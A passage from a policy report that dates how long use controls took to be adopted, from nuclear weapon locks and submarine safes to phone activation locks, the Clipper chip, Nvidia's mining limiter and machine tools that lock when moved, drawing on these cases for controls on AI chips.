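Blair has given two accounts of the background to the change. In 2004 he described it alongside his own campaign. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he had pressed it to consider the risk of terrorists seizing a launch centre, first in letters and then through members of Congress, and in 1977 he published an article on the subject with Garry Brewer. In 2015 he attributed the change to staffing costs. SAC wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That broke the two-person rule, and SAC needed a technical safeguard to compensate. The official history supports this second explanation. On that evidence, SAC accepted the lock because it allowed the command to relax a more expensive safeguard.

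The new panels came about fourteen years after the memorandum of August 1963, whereas in Europe the order came sixteen months after the warning. If the old panel counts as a lock, Minuteman had the hardware for years, but it was not activated. The old panel blocked nobody, so under a stricter definition that requires a control to do so, the first controlled missile dates from 1977. McNamara evidently counted the old panel as a lock without knowing that the two definitions differed.

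SAC objected that a crew expecting incoming warheads within half an hour could not risk waiting for a missing code. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) conceded in its 1978 official history that quick reaction was not "by any means compatible" with protection against an inadvertent launch. But Wiesner had answered most of this objection in 1962 by pointing out that the code could be sent with the launch order. The 1977 system worked this way, and Blair notes that a launch order with the unlock code included is no longer than a tweet. Crews still work this way. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the current Minuteman III.

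### Strategic bombers

The controls on long-range bombers are harder to date. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes a "Code Enable System" for bombs and cruise missiles carried by strategic bombers. Without the right code, the crew cannot power the circuits that prepare the weapon. Bombers therefore had a coded control by December 1996. They may have had one much earlier, since some American bombs already had locks that a crew could open from the cockpit. The delay after Kennedy's 1962 order could be anything up to 34 years, a range too wide to compare with the other cases or to show where progress stopped.

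SAC ran the bombers as well as the missiles, so it probably feared that locks would delay wartime orders for both. The fear was less reasonable for bombers, because they take hours to reach a distant target. That leaves much more time for a code to arrive, and for headquarters to resend it if the first message fails.

### American submarines

Until October 1997, the crew of an American missile submarine had everything on board that they needed to launch its missiles. A launch order came by radio, and the crew compared an authentication value in the message with a sealed copy kept on board under two-person control. If the two matched, the captain announced the release of nuclear weapons over the loudspeakers. The executive officer made a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit, and the missile technicians were to act only if they heard both. No lock prevented a launch if the crew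 agreed to ignore these procedures.

The Navy argued successfully for years that procedures were enough. Mel Lyman, a retired captain writing for the Naval Submarine League, says the Navy considered a lock redundant because firing from a submarine is so complicated and needs so many people, whereas two officers in a launch centre, or a pilot and co-pilot, might start a war on their own.

In a letter to the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s, Jerry Miller worried that locks on Trident, the Navy's newest missile system, would make it less reliable and so a weaker deterrent. A conference at Harvard in February 1986 had convinced him that there was an organised campaign to install them. He also thought the campaigners gave too little credit to the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. Like Wiesner in 1962, Miller had no failure rate to offer, and he suggested that some younger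 officers build a model to find out how much a lock would matter.

Pressure for a change came from Congress, as it had in 1960. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in February 1990 Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was pressing the Pentagon to commission a review by experts who were not responsible for the safety of nuclear weapons. He threatened to arrange one through the Senate if the Pentagon refused. Some senior officers had resisted calls for further safeguards.

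Defence secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, to consider coded controls for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy any American nuclear weapon after launch. The committee reported in 1992, but the government has released only a redacted version of its report. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon acted on the idea of coded controls at sea, but very little public information about what became of the proposal for destruct devices.

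The committee's technology group had considered electronic locks with cryptographic codes for every nuclear weapon system at sea, but the submarines got a safe instead. Lyman describes the recommendation as locking up one critical component of the missile system on board and sending the crew the combination only with a launch order. The Navy then required that the control not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or make the missiles less reliable. Crews still had to be able to test the system, fire unarmed test missiles and jettison a missile in an emergency. Because Britain had bought the same missile, the control also had to not alter the shared equipment.

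The engineers moved the captain's key, which the system needed for a launch, to a new safe with two combination locks. Both locks have the same combination and either one opens the door, so a single failed lock cannot stop a launch. Two groups on shore set the combination, and each knows only half of it. When a real order arrives, the crew works out the combination from a value in the message while other launch preparations continue.

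Lyman insists that this is not a permissive action link, because it locks a component of the system, not the individual weapons and launchers. It is still a hardware use control, since the crew cannot fire normally without something from outside.

The Navy accepted the safe, he writes, because with the Soviet Union gone it could accept being slightly less ready, and because a working combination would give a captain a second, independent proof that his order was genuine. Oddly, the committee also considered the possibility of a rogue crew and found that argument as fallacious as it had been during the Cold War. Strictly, then, the Navy adopted the control against false orders and never conceded the risk of a rogue crew, which had worried outsiders. The safe works against both risks, although a determined crew with cutting tools and several weeks at sea might get past it.

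| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | Nunn's demand, February 1990 | Cheney's order, between 1992 and January 1993 | 2 to 3 years |
| Fielding lag | Cheney's order | First safes, summer 1997 | About 5 years |
| Coverage lag | First safes | Whole fleet, summer 1997 | A few months |

Activation followed on 1 October 1997. Nunn's demand is an early point from which to measure the delay, since he asked for a review rather than a particular device. The time taken to field the device looks long for a safe with two combination locks, and design work may not account for all of it. President Clinton repeated Cheney's instruction in a directive after a 1994 review of nuclear policy, which suggests the matter was not yet settled. Installation across the fleet was quick because the fleet was small and no missiles had to be modified.

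The table also leaves out the longest part of the delay, the 37 years that American ballistic-missile submarines sailed without a lock after their first patrol in 1960. For most of that time, progress stalled before any decision because officials kept accepting the Navy's argument about large crews.

### Britain

Britain chose procedures over hardware locks for both its bombs and its submarines. According to *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Walker, 2019), the WE.177, Britain's main air-dropped bomb from the late 1960s, reached the Royal Air Force in 1966, and the stock grew to 270 by 1977. American laboratories had a lock ready for production in 1962, four years before the first delivery, so a British version could have been fitted from the start. That year, however, British ministers were arguing about whether to have a powerful new bomb at all. The Treasury's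 chief secretary wanted to cancel it, and the defence minister thought ten kilotons should be the limit for any tactical weapon.

Control of the bombs depended on who could give the order. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) traces the arrangements. Gower, a retired rear admiral, was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command. Before Britain had missile submarines, the authority to release weapons belonged first to the prime minister, then to deputies the prime minister had named, and as a last resort to the head of the RAF's bomber force. Once the WE.177 was in service, the government could also give NATO commanders some authority over tactical weapons after the prime minister had agreed to their release.

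The submarines took over the main deterrent in 1968. Gower writes that their system has no permissive action links, "either physical or electronic", because of a policy known as "last resort". Britain is so small that one massive attack could kill the prime minister, the deputies and everyone else who could send an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the submarine captains with instructions for that case, and the letter stays sealed on board. An enemy who destroyed the British government would still have to fear retaliation.

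A captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, whose account the physicist James Acton relays in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007). Radioing home would reveal the submarine's position, so the captain listens to broadcasts instead. One of the last checks, made over several days, is whether the BBC's morning radio news programme has gone off the air. The letter may order him to retaliate, put himself under American command, sail to Australia or use his own judgement.

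Officials have given other reasons in public, or none. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, shows that when Lord Kennet asked whether Britain's new Trident missiles would have coded locks like the American ones, the minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on such arrangements. In 2007 the defence ministry said that firing a Trident missile took a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, and that the coded safeguards "found in other systems are not relevant", according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

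The US Navy had used the ministry's argument for years. The argument became much weaker in 1997, when the Americans showed that a lock could be fitted on a submarine with the same missile and, by Lyman's account, would not delay a launch. The last-resort policy is a much stronger reason not to fit one. If the combination had to come from London, the submarine would be useless in exactly the situation that the letter is for. The government could seal the combination in the safe with the letter, but the crew would then be carrying its own code, as the Minuteman crews did before 1977. Britain therefore cannot have both a lock that restrains its captains and a deterrent that survives the loss of its government, and it has chosen the deterrent. British officials have not publicly treated the missing lock as a problem to be fixed, so the dating rule used here gives no start date from which to measure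 a delay.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

One person can carry a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile and use it to bring down an airliner near an airport. The danger has been public since September 1973, when Italian police arrested Palestinian militants with Soviet-made missiles of this kind near Rome's main airport. Guerrillas in Rhodesia used them to shoot down one airliner in 1978 and another in 1979. In November 2002, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired two at an Israeli airliner and missed.

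The Mombasa attack led governments to consider changing the weapon itself. In June 2003 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, agreed at Evian to study launch controls that would prevent the unauthorised use of new missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which arms-exporting states coordinate their export rules, later added a similar aim to its guidelines. Engineers and analysts have discussed options including an entry code, a part that expires unless the supplier renews it, and a satellite receiver that disables the weapon outside an approved area.

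None of these has become standard. June 2003 is a safe recognition date, though an official paper from the 1970s that called for a technical remedy would move it back by about thirty years. Progress stopped at the decision stage because agreeing to study a feature does not bind anyone to install it.

The best argument against such locks is that a soldier may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft, and a lock that delays the shot could get people killed. The Wassenaar guidelines therefore recommend that any control leave the weapon just as effective for its lawful user. Armies also hold hundreds of thousands of these missiles, many of them stored for decades, and a lock on new missiles would not stop a thief from using an old one. Governments have mostly preferred to guard their stockpiles better and to pay for the destruction of surplus missiles.

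### Handguns that recognise their owner

A "smart gun" fires only after it detects its owner's fingerprint or a radio tag in a ring or watch. Suspects sometimes grabbed police officers' pistols and shot the officers with them, so in the 1990s the US Justice Department paid Sandia, the laboratory that had developed early nuclear locks, to study smart guns for police use. Sandia reported in 1996 that no available technology fully met officers' needs. Colt, the gun maker, built prototypes in the same decade but never brought them to market.

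New Jersey legislators tried to encourage manufacturers to produce smart guns by guaranteeing a market for them. Under the state's Childproof Handgun Law of December 2002, once a smart gun was on sale anywhere in the United States, the state's attorney general would certify this. Three years later, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling nearly all other handguns.

A New Jersey law that would ban the sale of ordinary handguns once smart guns were sold anywhere in the country gave gun-rights supporters a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every shop. In 2014 dealers in California and Maryland prepared to stock the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fired only when it was close to a matching watch. Both met furious protests, and the Maryland dealer dropped the gun after receiving death threats. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the iP1 did not meet the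 law's definition of a smart gun, partly because anyone could fire it while the watch was near. The ban never took effect, and in 2019 New Jersey replaced it with a milder rule requiring dealers to stock at least one smart gun once the state has approved a model.

New Jersey's law was binding, but it depended on a smart gun reaching the shops, and progress stopped at fielding because the law helped to keep smart guns off the market. Opponents' strongest technical point was that a gun bought for self-defence has to fire at once, even if the owner's hands are wet or the battery is flat. They could add that the law exempted the police, who had been the original reason for the research. They were also right that, under the law, one smart gun on sale would lead to a ban on ordinary guns.

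The market has since restarted on a small scale. In 2023 Biofire, a Colorado company, began taking orders for a pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face recognition and costs about $1,500. Buying it is optional, which removes the opponents' best political argument but also means that the mix of guns in use will change very slowly. Americans own hundreds of millions of guns, and a well-kept pistol can last for generations.

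## Computers, phones and graphics cards

The makers of computers, phones and graphics cards can put a control into everything they sell, and most buyers never notice it, whereas Biofire has to persuade each customer to choose a pistol with a lock. Controls can therefore arrive quickly. Nvidia had one on sale a week after announcing it. But a security chip for PCs took more than twenty years to go from an industry plan to something ordinary owners had to switch on.

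### Security chips in PCs

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to agree on security hardware for PCs. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Trust us, we'll make your computer safe*, the companies wanted customers to feel more comfortable using PCs for electronic business. FIDIS's *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management* dates the founding to January, while eWeek's *Trusted Computing* dates it to October. This report uses 1999 as the recognition date because the founders were describing a problem they had the power to fix.

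Their remedy was the trusted platform module (TPM), a small processor that protects encryption keys and other secrets from attackers. It also records a digital fingerprint of each piece of code that runs as the computer starts, as Dark Reading's *New CPU Baseline for Windows 11 Will Ensure Better Security, Microsoft Says* explains. A TPM does not stop a computer from starting with altered code, but it can withhold the key to an encrypted disk if the fingerprints have changed, so a thief who tampers with a stolen laptop still can't read the files.

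With secure boot, the computer's firmware contains a list of trusted public keys and blocks start-up software unless the holder of a matching private key has signed it.

IBM was already putting encryption chips in its NetVista desktops when the alliance published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). When a new body called the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in April 2003, IBM was still the only company selling products that supported the specifications, Tech Monitor reported. One reason for the delay was that the alliance's rules let any of its 200 members delay or veto a decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules*. The new group gave the decisions to a few leading companies. The Trusted Computing Group says it published an improved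 specification in 2004, and that manufacturers began shipping a variety of business PCs with TPMs that year.

Businesses had a use for the chip because they kept confidential files on laptops and had staff to manage the keys. Home users had less reason to want it, and many suspected that film studios and software companies would use it to restrict how people used their own computers. Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* (2005) called the belief that TPMs were the same as copy protection a "whopper". But the suspicion was plausible, because a chip that can prove to an employer which software is running could also prove it to a film studio.

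### Installed but switched off

For most of the next decade and a half, a typical TPM did nothing. The manufacturer could install one on its own, but the chip protected nothing until someone turned it on in the computer's firmware settings and the operating system used it. The owner also needed a way to recover files if a repair changed the fingerprints or a password was lost. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, could use a TPM from 2007, but at first Microsoft included it only in the more expensive editions of Windows.

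Making Windows depend on a TPM chip would have shut out every customer whose PC lacked one, so Microsoft waited while the number of PCs with TPMs grew. From 2013 Intel and AMD built the same function into the firmware of many of their processors, which removed the need for a separate chip (Vumetric, *Windows 11 won't work without a TPM*, 2021). From 2016 Microsoft required new Windows 10 PCs to ship with a TPM (XDA Developers, *Here's why you can't run Windows 11 without a TPM*, 2021), but it did not require manufacturers or users to turn it on (Techyes, *Microsoft windows 11 tpm chips requirement security*).

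Secure boot had no such dormant period. Microsoft announced in September 2011 that PCs certified for Windows 8 would have to ship with it switched on, and these PCs went on sale in October 2012. Most owners didn't have to do anything, because Windows came already signed. People who wanted to install Linux objected that Microsoft was gaining control over what could run on a PC. Microsoft's rules required manufacturers to let owners of ordinary Intel-type PCs turn secure boot off.

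Microsoft finally made the TPM a requirement with Windows 11, which it announced in June 2021 and released that October. The new system also required a PC capable of secure boot. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) claimed that a combination of hardware-backed protections, including secure boot and disk encryption, had reduced malware by 60 per cent on tested devices. Microsoft did not isolate the TPM's contribution, so the figure is weak support for requiring the chip. Microsoft (2021) also said it had drawn on advice from the American, British and Canadian security agencies, but no government had ordered the change.

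New PCs had been required to include TPMs for five years, but Windows 11's TPM requirement still caused problems. Many computers then on sale met it only if the owner changed a firmware setting, according to Neowin's *Some thoughts on Microsoft's requirement for a TPM module in Windows 11*. Microsoft's compatibility checker rejected machines that ran Windows 10 well, and the company later admitted that it should have been clearer. XDA Developers reproduced a post showing the price of an add-on TPM rising from $24.90 to $99.90 in twelve hours.

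| Event | TPM | Secure boot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk recognised | 1999 | 2011 at the latest |
| Microsoft requires it in new PCs | 2016 | Announced September 2011 |
| First units on sale | By 2001 (IBM) | October 2012 |
| Microsoft activates it | October 2021 | October 2012 |

The TPM's stages came out of order, because IBM fielded the chip about fifteen years before Microsoft made it compulsory. A fielding lag measured from Microsoft's decision would therefore be negative. The long gap before activation meant that by 2021 Microsoft could require a TPM without excluding nearly everyone. CNAS hopes for the same benefit from the dormant controls it proposes for AI chips.

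It still excluded many people. PC makers had paid for the chips, but owners of older computers faced a larger cost, since they had to buy a new machine or stay on Windows 10. The web-traffic firm StatCounter estimated that about two-fifths of Windows PCs were still running Windows 10 when Microsoft ended free support for it in October 2025.

### Phones that a thief cannot set up

Consumer Reports, an American consumer magazine, estimated from a survey that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013, about twice as many as the year before. The first remedies were lists of stolen phones. In April 2012 the main American carriers agreed with the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to share such a list and refuse service to any phone on it. But a blocked phone still worked over Wi-Fi and on foreign networks that did not use the list.

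Apple announced a stronger remedy, Activation Lock, in June 2013 and released it that September as part of iOS 7, a free software update. Activation Lock links a phone to its owner's Apple account and stores that link on Apple's servers, so a thief can't remove it by erasing the phone. An erased phone has to contact the servers before anyone can set it up again, and the setup requires the owner's password.

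Because the lock came in a software update, it also reached phones that people already owned. Apple said in June 2014, about nine months after the lock's release, that 89 per cent of its mobile devices were running iOS 7, the version that introduced it. The lock was active on fewer devices, because owners first had to turn on Apple's Find My iPhone service. Apple began switching the lock on by default during setup with iOS 8, in September 2014.

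Apple made this decision under pressure from New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, who had started a campaign in June 2013 for a "kill switch" on every smartphone. Gascón said in November 2013 that mobile carriers had rejected Samsung's proposal to install anti-theft software on its phones, and that emails he had seen suggested they feared losing income from theft insurance. The carriers' trade association said it was concerned that hackers could use a kill switch to disable customers' phones.

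California then made a lock compulsory. According to Plural Policy's *SB 962* (2014), the governor signed Senator Mark Leno's bill on 25 August 2014, 200 days after its introduction on 6 February. It covered smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. The California Senate (2014) explained in its analysis that either the manufacturer or the operating system provider could supply the lock. The Register's *Super Cali signs a kill-switch, campaigners say it's atrocious* (2014) quotes the bill as requiring the lock to survive a hard reset, which restores a phone to its factory state.

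California's law only required a phone to prompt its owner to enable the anti-theft lock during setup. The owner could also turn the lock off later, as Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill-Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014) points out. News reports often overstated the requirement. Kopytoff (2014), in *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch*, wrote that the anti-theft features had to be on automatically, and E-Commerce Times' *California Lays Down the Kill-Switch Law* likewise contrasted the law with Minnesota's earlier opt-in law.

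| Stage | Apple's own lock | California's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lag, from April 2012 | 14 months | 28 months |
| Fielding lag | 3 months | At most about 10 months |

Apple's lock had been in use for eleven months when the governor signed the California law, so the law mattered more for other phones. Google added a comparable lock to Android in March 2015, a few months before the deadline. Both decision lags would be much longer if counted from 2002, when the British Parliament made it a crime to alter the number that identifies a phone, so that networks could block stolen phones. Apple's lag would then be eleven years.

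Schneiderman, Gascón and London's mayor reported in February 2015 that iPhone thefts had dropped by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco in the twelve months after the lock arrived, and that smartphone theft in London had halved. These are before-and-after figures from officials who had campaigned for the locks, and robberies of all kinds were also falling in New York.

The best evidence that the lock itself had an effect is the comparison with Samsung smartphones, which did not have one. In the first five months of 2014, thefts of Apple devices in New York fell while thefts of Samsung smartphones rose by more than 40 per cent. Better policing should have reduced both. The rise in Samsung thefts also suggests that some thieves switched brands, in which case the fall in iPhone thefts overstates the benefit to the public. Some of the rise may also reflect the growing number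 of Samsung phones in use.

A locked phone also keeps some value because thieves can sell it for parts. London's police said in October 2025 that they had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China.

Most owners seem to have welcomed the lock, which was free and protected their property. Apple paid for the engineering and the servers, and buyers of second-hand phones had the smaller burden of checking that the previous owner had released the lock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the California bill to make locks compulsory. One of its staff argued that "Technology is fast; the law is slow", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone 'kill switch'*.

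### The Clipper chip

Twenty years before the phone locks, the American government tried to put an encryption chip in telephones because police worried that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, had developed. The chip would encrypt calls, but the government would keep a way to decrypt them.

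Under this arrangement, called key escrow, each chip received a serial number and its own secret key during manufacture. The government split a copy of the key into two parts, neither usable alone, and gave them to separate agencies. EPIC, a privacy group, names the agencies as the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the speech. Each phone also sent the temporary key, encrypted with its chip's secret key, along with the chip's serial number. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both parts of the secret key and then unscramble the call. Splitting the key was meant to prevent abuse, since no single agency could listen in by itself.

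Clipper would have let the police hear what a criminal said on a phone but would not have stopped the criminal from using it, so it was closer to a reporting mechanism than to a use control. The same stages still apply, because Clipper had to be in the hardware and would have been useful only if most people who encrypted their calls used it.

The early stages of the Clipper chip took only ten months, from the presidential directive on 15 April 1993 to the approved standard in February 1994 (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). The true decision lag was longer, because the NSA must have recognised the problem before it designed the chip. AT&T built a phone encryption device around Clipper in 1993, and the Justice Department bought several thousand to create a market. According to *Clipper Chip*, a short history by the security company Exabeam, no other telephone device ever used the chip.

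Clipper failed because hardly anyone wanted to buy it. The standard was voluntary for the public, so companies and drug dealers alike could choose encryption to which no government held a key. By then anyone with a computer could get strong encryption as free software, whereas Clipper came only as a chip. Foreign customers had even more reason to refuse a phone whose calls American officials could decrypt.

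The government also struggled to show that Clipper was safe. Outside experts reviewed its encryption method and reported favourably in July 1993, but other cryptographers could not check the method because it was secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, so Clipper could fail against the people it was aimed at even if they bought it.

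Opposition had begun by the day after the announcement, when a civil liberties group was calling for a public debate, as the contents of PRIVACY Forum's *Special Issue on "Clipper" Encryption System* (1993) show. EFF, which later opposed California's phone bill, described the proposal as dead by 1996.

Historians disagree about which objection was decisive. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for the failure of key escrow: growing public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It notes that earlier scholars had done little to weigh them against each other. Two scholars it cites, Pednekar-Magal and Shields, argued that the White House gave up because Congress was about to pass a law ending the plan. But sales were already poor before Congress came close to doing so, which suggests that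 Clipper would have failed anyway for lack of buyers.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia had a different problem, because cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards it had meant for gamers. Miners use computers to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle in return for new coins. Graphics cards were good at mining Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ether's price rose from under $10 to nearly $800 in 2017. Miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find one. The miners broke no law, so their use was unauthorised only in the sense that Nvidia had sold the cards for another purpose.

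The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the American securities regulator, says that Nvidia's managers introduced a separate line of mining processors to protect the supply of cards for gamers while also selling to miners. Nvidia's quarterly report of 23 August 2017 already included sales from that line, so the recognition date is August 2017 at the latest. The case was about what Nvidia had told investors, and the company settled it without admitting or denying the findings.

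In January 2018, a card that had averaged $285 the previous June cost about $460, and Nvidia's next step was to ask shops to put gamers first, according to Game Informer's *Nvidia Pleads With Retailers To Put Gamers First* (2018). Its suggestions included a limit of two cards per order, but TechSpot pointed out that Nvidia had no way to make shops comply.

Nvidia first limited the cards themselves during the next boom. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February 2021 that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later. The limit was in the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, so Nvidia could add it without designing a new chip.

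The decision lag was therefore about three and a half years, and the fielding lag was a week, counted from the announcement. The true fielding lag was longer, since engineers must have begun the work before then. Much of the decision lag arose because mining collapsed in 2018, leaving little to fix for two years. Nvidia also had mixed incentives, because miners were paying customers. The SEC found that mining had been a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue, which rose 52 per cent year on year in one quarter of 2017.

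The crash gave Nvidia a stronger reason to act the next time. In 2018 miners sold off their used cards, which competed with new ones. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought Nvidia wanted to avoid a repeat and to move miners to its dedicated mining processors, which sold for higher prices. Nvidia said only that it wanted cards to reach gamers. The two aims are compatible, and both depended on making ordinary cards less attractive to miners.

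The first version of the limit held for less than a month. Nvidia prepared a stronger one, and *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that revised RTX 3060 cards would ship from mid-May. Later that month Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards on sale since late 2020 (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). It left out its most expensive card, the RTX 3090, which Smith says was less popular with miners because it took longer to pay for itself. Nvidia had revised its products within three months of the first launch.

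GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q2 FY22 results* (2021) reports that more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's current generation of gaming chips shipped with the limit in the quarter to 1 August 2021. By the next quarter, nearly all of that generation's desktop cards had it, the company's finance chief said, as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 84% Profitability Growth In Q3 Marred By Cautious Arm Deal Note*.

The limit covered a far smaller share of the cards in use. Nvidia had promised not to slow down cards that people already owned. Only about 20 per cent of its users had moved to any RTX card by the summer of 2021, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q2 FY2022 Earnings Call*, and that figure includes an older RTX generation with no limit. Fewer than one card in five can have had the limit, and miners could keep using the rest at full speed.

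It is hard to tell whether the limit got more cards to gamers. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took the 80 per cent figure to suggest that most cards had gone to gamers, but that figure covers only what Nvidia shipped and doesn't identify the buyers. Sales of the dedicated mining processors came to $266 million in that quarter, below the $400 million Nvidia had expected, and fell to $105 million in the next, according to Club386's *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed*. Those sales might have risen if miners had given up on gaming cards, but mining had also become less profitable, which could explain the fall by itself. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limit had still made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners, but gave no measurement.

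*NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reported that miners had partly or fully defeated every version of Nvidia's mining limit by 19 May 2022. On 15 September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About a month later Nvidia removed the limit from its drivers without mentioning the change in its release notes, according to *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (TechPowerUp, 2022).

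Nvidia had made every decision itself and paid for the engineering. Gamers wanted more cards in the shops, but few of them needed the limit on their own card, and those who mined in their spare time lost income because of it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested one card before and after Nvidia removed the limit, and the card's mining speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million guesses a second. The limit had therefore still been slowing mining for owners who had not found a way around it.

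## Machine tools, drones and satellite terminals that check where they are

Makers of machine tools, drones and satellite terminals have built controls that depend on where the equipment is or how it moves, whereas Nvidia's mining limit depended on what a graphics card was doing. Like anyone trying to control exported AI chips, these makers are dealing with equipment that is already in someone else's hands, often in another country. The time taken to put these controls into effect has varied widely. SpaceX cut off most Russian military terminals in Ukraine three days after the Ukrainian government ordered a list of approved terminals. The United States began fully enforcing remote identification for drones more than seven years after passing the law on it.

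### Machine tools that lock when moved

The same computer-controlled precision machine tool can cut metal into car parts or submarine propellers. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, exported advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. American officials said the machines let the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

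The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated their export controls. Toshiba Machine and its Norwegian partner, Kongsberg, had obtained export approval by understating what the goods could do, according to King's College London. Japan's trade ministry looked into the sale in early 1986, but company employees lied and destroyed documents, and the ministry closed its inquiry. It opened another only after a newspaper exposed the sale in March 1987, the Christian Science Monitor reported.

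A lock that detects movement would not have stopped this sale, because the machines went to the buyer that Toshiba Machine intended. The deception was in the licence application. In a September 1987 statement, the US administration blamed weak national export controls and called on allied governments to fix them (Reagan Library, 1987). Resale by an apparently honest customer is a separate risk and needs its own recognition date.

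The Japanese ministry relied on a written promise to prevent resale. Under a ministry circular dating from July 1992, buyers of controlled machines sign a pledge not to pass them on without the exporter's consent. The ministry had therefore probably recognised the resale risk by 1992, unless it added the pledge to the circular later.

A buyer who promises not to move a machine can still move it. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* gives the hypothetical example of a legitimate manufacturer in Eastern Europe selling its new machine at a 25 per cent premium to a dealer with a client in Iran. Japanese makers also had reason to worry about prosecution, because four former executives of Mitutoyo, which makes measuring devices, received prison sentences for export violations in 2007. By December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese builder, was fitting relocation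 detectors to every new machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). Other builders may have started earlier.

Mazak's machine tools have a detector that stops them restarting after any movement, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. DMG MORI, another builder, adds satellite positioning. Its staff register the coordinates of the approved site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second reading on site and must confirm that it matches the registered coordinates before the machine can run, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*. A machine moved without authorisation stays locked, so the detector is a use control that works even if the machine never contacts its maker.

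The ministry, by then called the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), at first rewarded the use of detectors. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）* (2009) allowed owners of machines with detectors to move them within a country without the exporter's prior consent, provided that ownership and the right of use did not change. In March 2014 METI made detectors compulsory for some "stock sales", in which an exporter ships machines to a dealer before anyone knows who the final customer will be. A major builder had adopted the detector within about 15 years of the 1992 circular, but METI took nearly 22 years to require it, and only for some exports.

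The industry objected to the scope of the 2014 rule. *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a request to METI from the Japanese export-control association CISTEC, accepted detectors for China and India, where the rule had made stock sales possible. But it asked for exemptions for seven destinations where exporters had previously been free to make stock sales without detectors, including Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam. CISTEC argued that Japanese builders already carried a heavier burden than their Western rivals.

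Relocation detectors inconvenience honest owners whenever they need to move a machine. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) advises them to consult the supplier first, even if they are evacuating from a disaster. One of the warning plaques it reproduces says that excessive vibration can also stop the machine, so an earthquake might lock a tool that nobody has moved. A locked machine also leaves the legal position unsettled. In Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the industry asked METI not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach of the buyer's pledge if photographs showed that the detector had disabled the machine.

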